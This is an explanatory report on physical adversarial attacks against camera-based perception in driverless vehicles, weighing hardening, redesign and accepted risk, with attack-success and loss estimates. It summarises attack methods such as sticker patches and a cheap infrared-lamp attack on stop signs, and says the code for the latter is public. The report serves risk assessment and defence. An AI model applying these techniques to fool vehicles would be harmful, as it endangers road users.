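# Defending perception systems against physical adversarial attacks: how much to spend, and when redesign is cheaper

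## Physical attacks on perception, and the choice between hardening and redesign

A perception system is the part of a machine that senses its surroundings. It consists of sensors, such as cameras, and the models that turn the sensors' signals into objects, signs or identities the machine acts on. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and face recognition systems all have one. A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the world in front of a sensor, or to the light or signal reaching it, that makes the model err. The usual example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a human driver reads easily but a model misclassifies. Operators of these machines have to decide how much to spend on defense and what to spend it on, because making the model harder to fool and redesigning the machine to depend less on the model cost different amounts.

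### From image to action

A driverless vehicle works in three stages, which *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks, calls perception, planning and control. In perception, a camera takes a picture, and a neural network, a model that has learned its task from examples, lists the objects in it. For each object, the list gives a box marking where it is, a label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. Planning software uses that list and the vehicle's position to choose a path and a speed. Control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

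Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. If a stop sign is missing from the list of objects, the planner treats the junction as having no stop sign. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, add that there is little or no human oversight between stages, and that later stages can amplify an early error as well as pass it on. They think the risk increases when a single network turns images into driving commands, as in some newer designs.

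Many vehicles carry sensors besides cameras. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar works similarly with radio waves, producing a coarser picture but also measuring speed. Waymo's driverless Jaguar taxis have both, along with 29 cameras. But cameras are cheaper, and the traffic-sign recognition that carmakers sell relies on them.

### Attacks by effect and cost

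In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that would pass for graffiti. Their model read the sign as Speed Limit 45 in most of the video frames they took from a moving car.

The experiment did not test a production car, so it is limited evidence about attacks on real ones. The team attacked classifiers that it had built itself and knew everything about. A classifier labels a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. Detectors are harder to fool, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), because the attack has to work in many candidate boxes of different sizes.

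Attackers can want different errors. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks by what the attacker is after:

- In a hiding attack, a real object disappears from the system's output, and the vehicle drives on as if it were not there.
- In an appearing attack (Chakraborty and Chen say "creation"), the system reports an object that does not exist. A printed poster of a person in front of a vehicle may be enough to bring it to an abrupt halt.
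- In a misclassification attack, the system finds the object and gives it the wrong label, as when a patched stop sign comes out as a speed limit sign.

For estimating losses, an attack's category matters less than what the vehicle does. Whether a stop sign is hidden or misread, the vehicle fails to stop. An appearing attack makes the vehicle stop unexpectedly, which risks a rear-end collision.

Attacks also differ a good deal in how expensive and practical they are. Anyone can put up a poster. Chakraborty and Chen describe a laser rig that works well but costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and stands in full view of the street. They doubt that many people would use it.

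Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure, internal settings and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most feed the system inputs and watch the outputs, or prepare the attack on another model and hope it carries over. Attacks that rely on partial knowledge are usually called gray-box. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box tests useful mainly for finding out how bad the worst case is. Researchers disagree about how close a street attacker could get to white-box knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box set-up by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a good approximation of a car's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic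 Sign Recognition* and wrote that no method yet does this in general for the closed systems that carmakers sell, which would make a white-box success rate closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how often real attacks would succeed.

Fooling the model is also different from fooling the vehicle. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars' displays still responded to the absent sign, because the software stores a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it. A hiding attack on such a car has to work the whole time the sign is detectable, because a single detection is enough to store it, while an appearing attack has to work only once. In their example, a hiding attack and an appearing attack each fool the model in half of the frames, but only the appearing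 attack fools the car.

An attack succeeds at the system level when it makes the whole machine act wrongly, and these are the attacks that cost an operator money. Most published success rates for attacks on traffic signs measure the effect on the model alone.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adaptive attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. The two sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built had clean accuracies of 91% and 95.7% on their test sets. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still gets right, and it is meaningful only when the attack is named. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one undefended stop-sign detector against several digital attacks, which alter the image but not the sign itself. The detector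 still found 61% of the signs under one attack and 89% under another, even though the second attack has the stronger reputation.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. NIST notes that researchers in this field have a history of testing new defences against fairly weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them later. Robust accuracy measured without adaptive attacks may therefore hold against the first attackers a new defence faces, but it is a poor guide to how the defence will perform against attackers who have studied it.

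### Four options

An operator who knows that a perception system is vulnerable to physical attacks can accept the risk, harden the system, redesign the machine so that less depends on that system, or withdraw the function. The operator can also combine these options, for instance by hardening a detector while engineers work on a redesign.

Accepting the risk means leaving the system unchanged and bearing whatever harm the attacks cause. This can be the right choice where attacks are rare or their effects mild. How much risk is tolerable depends on the use, and NIST calls it "highly contextual".

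Withdrawing the function means the machine stops doing what an attacker could exploit. A car with a driver may lose little by this. Two of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested do not recognise stop signs, another does not recognise speed limits, and their drivers read those signs themselves. A driverless vehicle has nobody to take over, so withdrawal may mean taking it off the road.

Hardening means making the existing model, or the checks on its output, harder to fool while basing the decision on the same input. Redesign means changing what the decision depends on. The operator can use other sensors, maps or authenticated signals (messages whose sender the machine can verify), or change the rules, procedures and operating limits for the machine.

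### Where hardening ends and redesign begins

Retraining the sign detector is hardening. The operator adds correctly labelled pictures of attacked signs to the training data and trains the model again. Chen and colleagues observe that this takes more computing than ordinary training and may lower performance on clean images. After retraining, the vehicle still stops at a junction because the camera model detects a stop sign. Filtering the image before it reaches the model is also hardening, because the decision still depends on that one model's output.

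Taking sign positions from a map is redesign. Waymo maps an area in detail, including its stop signs, before its cars operate there. According to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*, the maps can also include "implied" stop signs for parking lots that have no physical sign. A car stops at an implied sign without its cameras having to read one, so a sticker cannot cause a misreading there.

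Maps also help prevent errors that no attacker caused. In Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* (2021), the Gartner analyst Michael Ramsey discusses a Tesla whose camera-based system mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. He explains that a detailed map would have shown no traffic lights in that area. An operator who buys a map for security therefore benefits from it even in a year without attacks.

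A design that compares what the camera detects with a map is harder to classify as hardening or redesign. *Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), a Waymo patent, describes such a design, though the patent does not prove that any car uses it. When the vehicle's sensors detect what looks like a stop sign, the computer compares its position, size and angle with the signs on the map. If they match, the computer uses the map's information on whether the sign applies and how to respond. If they do not, it works out whether the sign applies from other clues, such as the sign's height, its place relative to the lane and whether a person is standing next to it.

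That procedure starts only when the sensors detect a sign, so if stickers hide the sign, the comparison never begins and the map gives no protection. The map gives some protection against an appearing attack, because a sign that is not on the map is at least a reason for doubt. As described, the procedure is closer to hardening, since the map serves as a check on what the sensors detect. If the map entry alone made the vehicle stop, whether or not the camera detected anything, the same map and camera would amount to a redesign. A workable test for telling the two apart is to ask which input the vehicle needs to make the decision.

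Silver and colleagues had good reason not to let the map rule out unmapped signs, because crossing guards hold up stop signs, school buses fold them out, and road crews put up temporary ones. A vehicle that takes its fixed signs from a map still has to read these with its sensors, so the redesign solves only part of the problem.

Redesign can also create new vulnerabilities. A vehicle that stops where the map has a sign must know its own position, and Khan and colleagues list false satellite-positioning signals among the attacks on positioning. Adding sensors can improve on a camera alone. Waymo (2021) describes how lidar can help its cars recognise that a stop sign in the camera image is really a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. But the vehicle then depends on the software that reconciles the sensors, and Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target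 that software, or several sensors together. Of the 48 papers they count, 16 propose combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether the combination withstands the attack in question.

### What the operator has to compare

Every option has an up-front cost, a yearly upkeep and a yearly residual loss. Upkeep is the cost of keeping the measure effective through retraining, testing, monitoring and replacing defences that attackers have beaten. Residual loss is what the operator still expects to lose to attacks once the measure is in place. The best option is the one with the lowest total of all three over the system's remaining years in service.

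Accepting the risk costs nothing up front, and almost all of its cost is residual loss. Withdrawing the function removes the loss from attacks on it, but the operator gives up whatever the function earned, which should be counted as a cost. The system's remaining life matters because an expensive redesign needs years of avoided losses to pay for itself, so a redesign that is sensible for a new fleet can be wasteful for one the operator is about to scrap.

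The choice between hardening and redesign should not depend on money already spent. An operator who has paid for several rounds of retraining cannot recover that money, so it is not a reason to pay for another round or to avoid a redesign. Any improvement from those rounds still counts, because the residual loss from keeping the detector is lower if it is now harder to fool.

Engineers' wages and map licences cost about the same whether there is one attacker a year or a hundred, but the residual loss grows with every successful attack. An option that is too expensive at a low attack rate can therefore become the cheapest at a higher one.

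A hypothetical operator has 5,000 driverless delivery vehicles in service, a type that Khan and colleagues describe as commercially available. The vehicles read traffic signs by camera, and nobody is aboard to correct them. If a few stickers keep a vehicle from detecting a stop sign throughout its approach, it drives into the junction. The operator can pay for the consequences as they arise, retrain the detector and update the fleet, or have engineers build a map of sign positions to determine where the vehicles stop. It can also withdraw the vehicles from every road where they must obey signs, but that would probably end the delivery business. Because the vehicles are already in use, any design change is a retrofit, and each month of engineering leaves one month less of service to recover the cost.

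## How often attacks would be tried and how often they would work

An operator's expected yearly loss from attacks is the number of attack encounters its machines have in a year, multiplied by the share that succeed at the system level and by the average cost of a success. An attack encounter is one occasion when a machine in service meets an object or signal that somebody has altered to fool it. The cost of a success depends on crashes, delays and liability, and needs a separate estimate. The number of encounters depends mostly on what attackers want and can afford, while the share that succeed depends mostly on the machine, so the evidence for the two comes from different sources.

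### From altered signs to encounters

One altered sign can cause many encounters, one each time a fleet vehicle passes it before somebody removes it. An operator can estimate its yearly encounters by multiplying the number of signs altered on its routes each year by the days each one stays up and the number of its vehicles that pass it each day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people alter six stop signs a year on the routes of the operator with 5,000 delivery vehicles. If each sign stays up for five days and two of the operator's vehicles pass it per day, the operator has 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 encounters a year.

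The operator knows from its route records how often its vehicles pass a sign, and road authorities can tell it how quickly they replace damaged signs. The number of altered signs is harder to find out. The vehicles' logs are of limited help, because a successful hiding attack leaves no detection to log, and someone can spot the missing detection only by comparing the log with a map of the signs.

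How easily people notice an attack also affects the count. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch that runs along the edge of a traffic sign and leaves the numbers and symbols uncovered. They chose this design because an attacker has to put a patch up in advance and leave it there, and drivers soon notice one that covers the part they read. A patch that road crews overlook stays up longer, so more vehicles pass it, even if no more people carry out attacks.

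### Which attacks people would bother with

Chakraborty and Chen tried to rank attacks by how likely anyone is to use them. They collected 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against the perception systems of driverless vehicles and sorted the attacks into eight types. They then listed seven factors that bear on an attacker's choice: how much the attacker must know about the system, how often the attack succeeds, how well it holds up in different weather and light, how hard it is to set up, how easily people notice it, how much it costs, and whether researchers have tried it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle.

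The first assessment scores each attack only on effort, visibility and cost. Each factor gets a mark of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher marks being better for the attacker, and the attack's risk score is the product of the three marks.

| Attack type | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a poster of a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch stuck on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
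| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound aimed at the camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The three highest-scoring types are all printed or painted surfaces. The $10,000 laser rig is typical of the bottom of the table. It needs a function generator, an oscilloscope, an amplifier, a laser diode, lenses and a camera that tracks the target, and its operator must aim precisely.

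The scores rank attacks, but an operator cannot convert them into yearly rates. Chakraborty and Chen chose the marks themselves, call them subjective, and think real values would require a user study. Multiplying the marks is also only a scoring convention, because probabilities that depend on separate factors do not generally combine by multiplication, even when the factors are independent. A poster scores 27 times as high as a laser, but posters would not necessarily be 27 times as common. The number of papers about an attack is no better as a guide, since researchers publish on attacks for reasons that no criminal would share. The operator can use the table to order its own tests, starting with posters and patches.

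### When attacks get cheaper

A ranking that depends on cost goes out of date when costs fall. In 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, described an infrared attack that needs less than $50 of equipment. Earlier infrared attacks used lasers that cost thousands of dollars, and infrared projectors cost tens of thousands. The attacker prints a pattern of small squares on transparent film, at about 10 cents a sheet, and puts the film in front of an infrared lamp that shines on a sign. People cannot see infrared light but many camera sensors detect it, so the pattern shows only in the camera's image. The lamp and film fit in a box of roughly 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres, small enough to hide behind a bush.

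On Chakraborty and Chen's scale, this attack would deserve full marks for cost and stealth. A middle mark for deployment seems fair, because someone has to line up the pattern with the sign using a live camera feed. Infrared light would then rise from 0.04 to 0.67, the same score as patches.

The attack also worked well from a moving car. At 10 and 30 km/h, it had the intended effect in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the speed and the output the team wanted from the model. But Zimmer and colleagues used openly available models and their own cameras, which had no infrared filters. They did not test a commercial vehicle.

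Daylight limits the attack further. The brightest surroundings in their physical tests measured about 1,100 lux, while Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on the sunny afternoons when they tested commercial cars. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, the success rate for getting a German stop sign misread as a speed limit sign fell from 76% in near darkness to about 1% at 5,000 lux. For American signs, it fell from 98% to 26%. Operators that deliver at night therefore have more reason to worry about infrared lamps than those that deliver around noon.

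Attacks also take skill. To test three published hiding attacks, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild them with advice from the original researchers, because none of the three teams had released its code. Few vandals could do that. Zimmer and colleagues have released their code, and generating a pattern takes about four minutes. An attacker who downloads it still needs a model to optimise the pattern against, and the pattern may not work on the target. In simulation, patterns the team made for one classifier fooled a different one 56% to 77% of the time. AI coding tools may make it easier to rebuild an attack whose code is not public, but any estimate of how much easier would be a guess.

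### Crude interference

Someone who only wants a vehicle to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or take it down. Someone who wants to hold up a driverless vehicle can use a row of traffic cones, without knowing how its detector works. For the purpose of hardening, neither is an adversarial attack, because the model is correct to detect the cones and to find no visible stop sign.

An operator should count crude interference separately from adversarial attacks because different measures work against it. Retraining a detector on pictures of signs with stickers does not help it detect a stop sign covered by a bag, but a vehicle that gets sign positions from a map will stop in both cases. Counting 40 covered signs as 40 adversarial attacks would lead the operator to overestimate the losses that retraining can prevent, which would make hardening look better than it should compared with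 redesign.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, concluded that ordinary ways of hiding something are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial ones. One experiment tried to stop software from recognising speakers by their voices. The software identified the speaker correctly in 82% of unaltered recordings. A crafted attack, which added changes too faint for people to notice, reduced that to 70%. Plain static, which required no knowledge of any model, reduced it to 56%, and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the crafted attack, because the team had designed it to fool software that transcribes speech.

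An attacker might use a crafted sticker rather than cover a stop sign with a bag because people do not notice the sticker. A missing stop sign endangers every driver at the junction, and one of them will probably report it. Crafted attacks are therefore likely to appeal to people who want machines to fail while human drivers carry on as usual, or who do not want anyone to find out what happened. There are probably fewer of these people than people who would vandalise a sign.

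Chakraborty and Chen counted papers, and the other teams staged their own attacks, so none of their figures measures how often vehicles in service are maliciously attacked. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting a threat assessment by asking whether an adversary wants to interfere with this particular system, and then what the adversary could plausibly do and what it would cost. To answer the first question, a delivery company may need to look at local opposition, competitors and disputes with former employees before any research on stickers.

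### From digital images to printed patches

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small classifier that labelled 73% of its test images correctly, and attacked it with five different amounts of knowledge:

| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal settings | 65 |
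| The training data and the network's design | 63 |
| The network's design only | 58 |
| The training data only | 57 |
| None of these | 55 |

Keeping the model secret helped surprisingly little. Under attack, the classifier was right on 8% of images when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and 18% when the attacker had none, which is still too low to be useful in practice. But the attacker in this experiment could change every pixel of the image, which nobody can do by altering a road sign. The images also came from one very uniform collection, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have made it easy to train a close substitute for the model.

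Their attack worked much less well in drone trials. A drone filmed a Jeep driving across rough country with printed patches on it, and three detectors searched the video for vehicles. The team had complete knowledge of all three detectors. When they added the patches to the images digitally, the detectors found almost nothing. Printed patches confused the detectors at some heights, causing them to report one Jeep as two objects, but above about 100 feet the pattern was too small for the camera to resolve and the effect disappeared. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch the ground.

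The problem of distance applies only partly to roads, because a car gets within a few metres of a sign, where any sticker is clearly visible. The study is also from 2022, and attacks have improved since. The gap between digital and printed patches is the more useful finding for a vehicle operator, because many published success rates come from tests of digital patches.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to track it. An attacker has better odds at a stop sign. At the same frame rate, a car that can first detect the sign from 30 metres away and drives at 25 mph records only about 80 frames before reaching it, and the chance that the patch works in all 80 is about 45%. Both calculations assume that errors in different frames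 are unrelated.

Several sensors should lower an attacker's chances, because a printed patch does not change what a radar receives. Zhang and colleagues expect that most attacks of the time would fail against a system that combines sensors well. They warn that a simple vote between sensors may not be enough, and give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had lidar, radar and a camera, and nobody had attacked it. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. An operator should not assume that attacks will rarely succeed just because its vehicles have several sensors.

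### Four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues' tests are more useful for estimating system-level success, because the team recorded what each car displayed to its driver rather than a model's output on single images. They tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. They estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test.

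Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, whose inventors had shown that they carried over to unfamiliar models. RP2 comes from the group that put stickers on a stop sign in 2017. Because the software in commercial cars is secret, they made a version of each attack against each of two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, which gives five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks and two detectors for each pairing made 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times.

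All the cars read every unaltered sign. An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The attack succeeded on all three drives in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the rest. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the three attacks against unfamiliar models in the original papers.

Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the failures. In the original laboratory set-ups, the rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better. The laboratory rates also did not predict which attack would do best on real cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that worked.

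Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition, where two of the six attacks worked every time. The attacks had no effect on the other car that reads stop signs, so the 6.67% average understates the success rate on the first car and overstates it on the second.

Three drives per combination is also a small sample. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that more drives would be unlikely to change the results, since a car gets many chances to detect the sign on each approach and the outcome never varied. They add that 30 drives per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed.

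### Why a stored sign makes hiding harder

Wang and colleagues also calculated how the sign memory they found in three of the four cars changes an attack's chances. They divide the approach into detection moments, each just long enough for the software to detect and store a sign. If the car can first detect the sign at distance d, drives at speed v and needs time t to store it, the number of moments is

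m = d / (v × t).

Let f₁ be the chance that the attack fools the model in the first moment, f₂ the chance in the second, and so on. Since a hiding attack has to work in every moment and an appearing attack in only one, their chances at the system level are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

Suppose an attack has a 0.9 probability of working in each of ten moments. A hiding attack must work in all ten, so it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so it is almost certain to succeed, with a one in ten billion chance of failing every time. Ten is a plausible number, since a car that detects signs at 30 metres and drives at 25 mph has ten moments if it takes a little over a quarter of a second to store a sign.

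This calculation assumes that the moments are independent, but on a real road they are not entirely independent. A sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably still fool it at 19. If the result at the first moment determined all the later results, both attacks would succeed with probability 0.9. This hiding attack's real chance of success is probably between 0.35 and 0.9.

An average success rate can also obscure a short stretch of road where an attack fails. Wang and colleagues tested RP2 with full knowledge of the detector. It hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over the whole approach, but fell to 6.6% when the calculation included sign memory.

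Under the formula, a hiding attack is less likely to work on a slower car, because the car has more moments in which to detect the sign. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. At 25 mph, their cars would have had a fifth as many detection moments, so some hiding attacks that failed on the roof might work on a road, and 6.67% may be too low for a vehicle at normal speed. A delivery vehicle driving at 12.5 mph instead of 25 would have twenty detection moments instead of ten, and the hiding attack's chance of working would drop from 0.35 to 0.12.

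Sign memory explains much of the difference between the results in the original papers and those on commercial cars, but not all of it. When Wang and colleagues applied the formula to attacks on six unfamiliar detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% at the system level. But the one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks beat does store signs. Something else must have protected the car without sign memory, and nobody outside the company can say what because the software is secret.

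For appearing attacks, the laboratory rates are too low rather than too high. Wang and colleagues did not try these attacks on the cars, but they calculated system-level success rates from tests on detectors. Against unfamiliar detectors, the rate was 12.4% for the hiding version of SIB and 64.2% for the appearing version. An appearing version of RP2 that fooled a known detector in fewer than 70% of frames had a system-level rate of 98.2%. An operator worried about vehicles braking for signs that do not exist would therefore underestimate the danger by using per-frame rates.

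Misclassification is harder to predict. If the software keeps its first reading of a sign, the attack has to work from as far away as the car can read the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work just before the car passes it. Wang and colleagues did not test which method the cars use.

### Putting the rates into a loss estimate

Suppose the delivery operator has 60 encounters a year, an invented figure, and all of them are attacks meant to keep its vehicles from detecting stop signs. At the 51.6% average success rate of published attacks, it would expect 31 successes a year. At the 6.67% measured on commercial cars, it would expect four. Whatever a success costs, the expected yearly loss is nearly eight times as high at the laboratory rate as at the commercial-car rate. At the 90% that Ji and colleagues report as their best result, it would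 be more than thirteen times as high.

This mistake is easy to make because a paper's abstract usually gives the laboratory rate, and it can lead the operator to pay for a redesign that the real losses would not justify. The 6.67% rate is also wrong for some operators, because it includes speed limit signs, on which every attack failed, and assumes the attacker picks one of the six available versions blindly. An attacker who can rent the same car and watch its dashboard can try all six first and keep the one that works.

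| Success rate | Where it comes from | Successes in 60 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | Average in the original papers | 31 |
| 6.67% | 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars | 4 |
| 16.7% | 2 of 12 combinations, stop signs only | 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 2 cars that read stop signs, if the attacker tries all six versions first | 30 |

The last row deserves little weight because it comes from just two cars, but it does show how much the rates depend on whether attackers can rehearse. Anyone can rent a popular car. A delivery vehicle that the operator does not sell is harder to practise on, and one without a dashboard gives an attacker less feedback. For such a fleet, the rates for an attacker who cannot rehearse are more realistic.

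Four successes a year is also an average, and the number would vary widely from year to year. All the operator's vehicles run the same software, and on the commercial cars an attack either always worked or never did, so if one vehicle misses an altered sign, the next will probably miss it too. With six altered signs a year, ten encounters at each, and a 6.67% chance that any one sign carries an attack that works, the operator would have no successful attacks in about two years out of three. In the remaining years it would have around twelve on average, or fewer if it found the sign after the first crash. A few years without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that the average rate is low.

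The operator can replace much of this guesswork by driving its own vehicles past altered signs, at their usual speeds and in their usual light, and counting whole approaches instead of frames. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to drive past 14 different signs three times each, so even a much larger test would take only days. If an attack fails on 30 out of 30 approaches, the operator can be reasonably confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 10%.

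## What a successful attack costs, and who pays

At the success rate measured on commercial cars, the operator with 5,000 delivery vehicles can expect about four successful attacks a year. Most would cost the operator almost nothing, because the junction will usually be empty when a vehicle misses a stop sign. The average cost of a successful attack depends on how often these attacks lead to something worse.

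### Adding up the loss

The operator can list the possible losses, estimate the chance of each one after a successful attack, and multiply that chance by the cost of the loss. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Loss | Chance per success | Cost to the operator if it happens | Average per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to vehicles and property | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Injury or death, after insurance | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
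| Vehicle out of service | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
| Investigation | 10% | $75,000 | $7,500 |
| Recall or software update | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Suspended permit | 0.1% | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Customers lost afterwards | 0.1% | $30 million | $30,000 |
| Total | | | $180,000 |

Four successful attacks a year would cost $720,000 on average. The $100 million for a suspension is based on all 5,000 vehicles standing idle for 200 days, with each losing $100 a day in revenue minus the costs that stop when it is parked, such as electricity. Using revenue without subtracting these costs would overstate the loss.

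Some of these costs arise once per altered sign rather than once per successful attack. If ten vehicles miss the same stop sign because of the same stickers, the operator investigates once and updates its software once. The chances in the table should therefore be lower for an operator that expects each altered sign to cause many successful attacks.

### Cruise in October 2023

An accident in San Francisco, though not an attack, shows how far the cost of a suspension can exceed the direct harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi detected her and stopped, but its software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision. The taxi then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

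Mathews (2024) reported in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* that Cruise settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, for incomplete crash reports. The other consequences were much larger. California took away Cruise's driverless permit, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. It laid off about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion.

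*GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) reports restructuring charges for Cruise of $478 million in 2023 and $1.1 billion in 2024. The suspension caused only part of this, as General Motors attributes the charges to the 2023 pause, the indefinite delay of a new vehicle and the merging of Cruise's engineering work into its own. About half of the 2024 charge came with the decision to stop funding robotaxis. The 2023 charge, which was 40 to 60 times the settlement, is probably the closest figure to the cost of the suspension because all of it fell in the three months after the accident.

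When General Motors left the robotaxi business, it cited the time and resources needed to scale up and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not blame the accident, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Lost trade is also hard to value because Cruise was already losing money. General Motors had planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion in revenue by 2025, but KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the unit had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million in revenue. Its adjusted yearly loss fell from $2.7 billion in 2023 to $1.7 billion in 2024, when it was operating much less. A profitable delivery fleet, by contrast, would lose income from the first day of a suspension.

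Cruise also made its position worse by leaving details out of its reports. The NHTSA discovered the omissions only when it watched video it had requested, and California's regulators concluded that Cruise had not been forthcoming. An operator that reports fully might get its permit back sooner. Full reporting may be difficult after an attack, however, because the operator may not know at first why its vehicle ignored a stop sign. Keeping the camera recordings from before and after every crash would help, and would cost little compared with a longer suspension.

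### Losses with no past case

If an operator finds no past attacks that led to a suspension, it may leave the last two rows out of the table. Its estimate would then fall from $720,000 a year to $200,000, which could make a worthwhile defence look too expensive.

The absence of past suspensions is only weak evidence that the risk is low. With four successful attacks a year and a 0.1% chance of suspension after each, the operator would have its permit suspended about once in 250 years. Ten years without a suspension would be unsurprising even if the chance were several times higher. Even if the whole industry had recorded 100 successful attacks without a suspension, the chance per success could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. At 3%, the last two rows would add $3.9 million to the average cost of a successful attack.

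It is better to keep these rows and calculate the total for several probabilities. At 0.01%, suspension and lost customers add $13,000 per successful attack, and at 1% they add $1.3 million. Suspensions that had other causes can help narrow the range, because a regulator deciding whether to ground a fleet will probably care more about what the vehicle did, and whether the others would do the same, than about who caused it. Vehicles running identical software would probably behave the same way.

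Cruise's losses are also a poor estimate of what another operator would lose, because they reflect the size of Cruise's business and its parent company's decisions. A small operator cannot lose more than its business is worth.

### The operator's loss and society's loss

The injury row in the table includes only what the operator pays. To value deaths from society's point of view, US government analysts use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department updated the figure in March 2026. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million, so an operator that still uses it could undervalue deaths by more than a third.

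The value of a statistical life reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price of a person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. A court award or settlement can be much higher or lower.

Insurance is one reason the operator pays less than the full harm. Higher premiums for riskier fleets would return the cost to their operators, but an insurer with no claims history for altered signs can hardly tell a hardened fleet from an unhardened one, so it is unlikely to charge less for the hardened one.

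Limited liability can also leave victims with part of the cost. If a company worth $20 million has $10 million of insurance and causes $50 million of harm, the victims cannot recover the last $20 million from it. Its owners lose the company at most, so $500 million of harm would cost them no more than $50 million would.

Some of the operator's losses are not losses to society. Customers who leave after an accident mostly take their business to a competitor, and a fine moves money from the company to the government.

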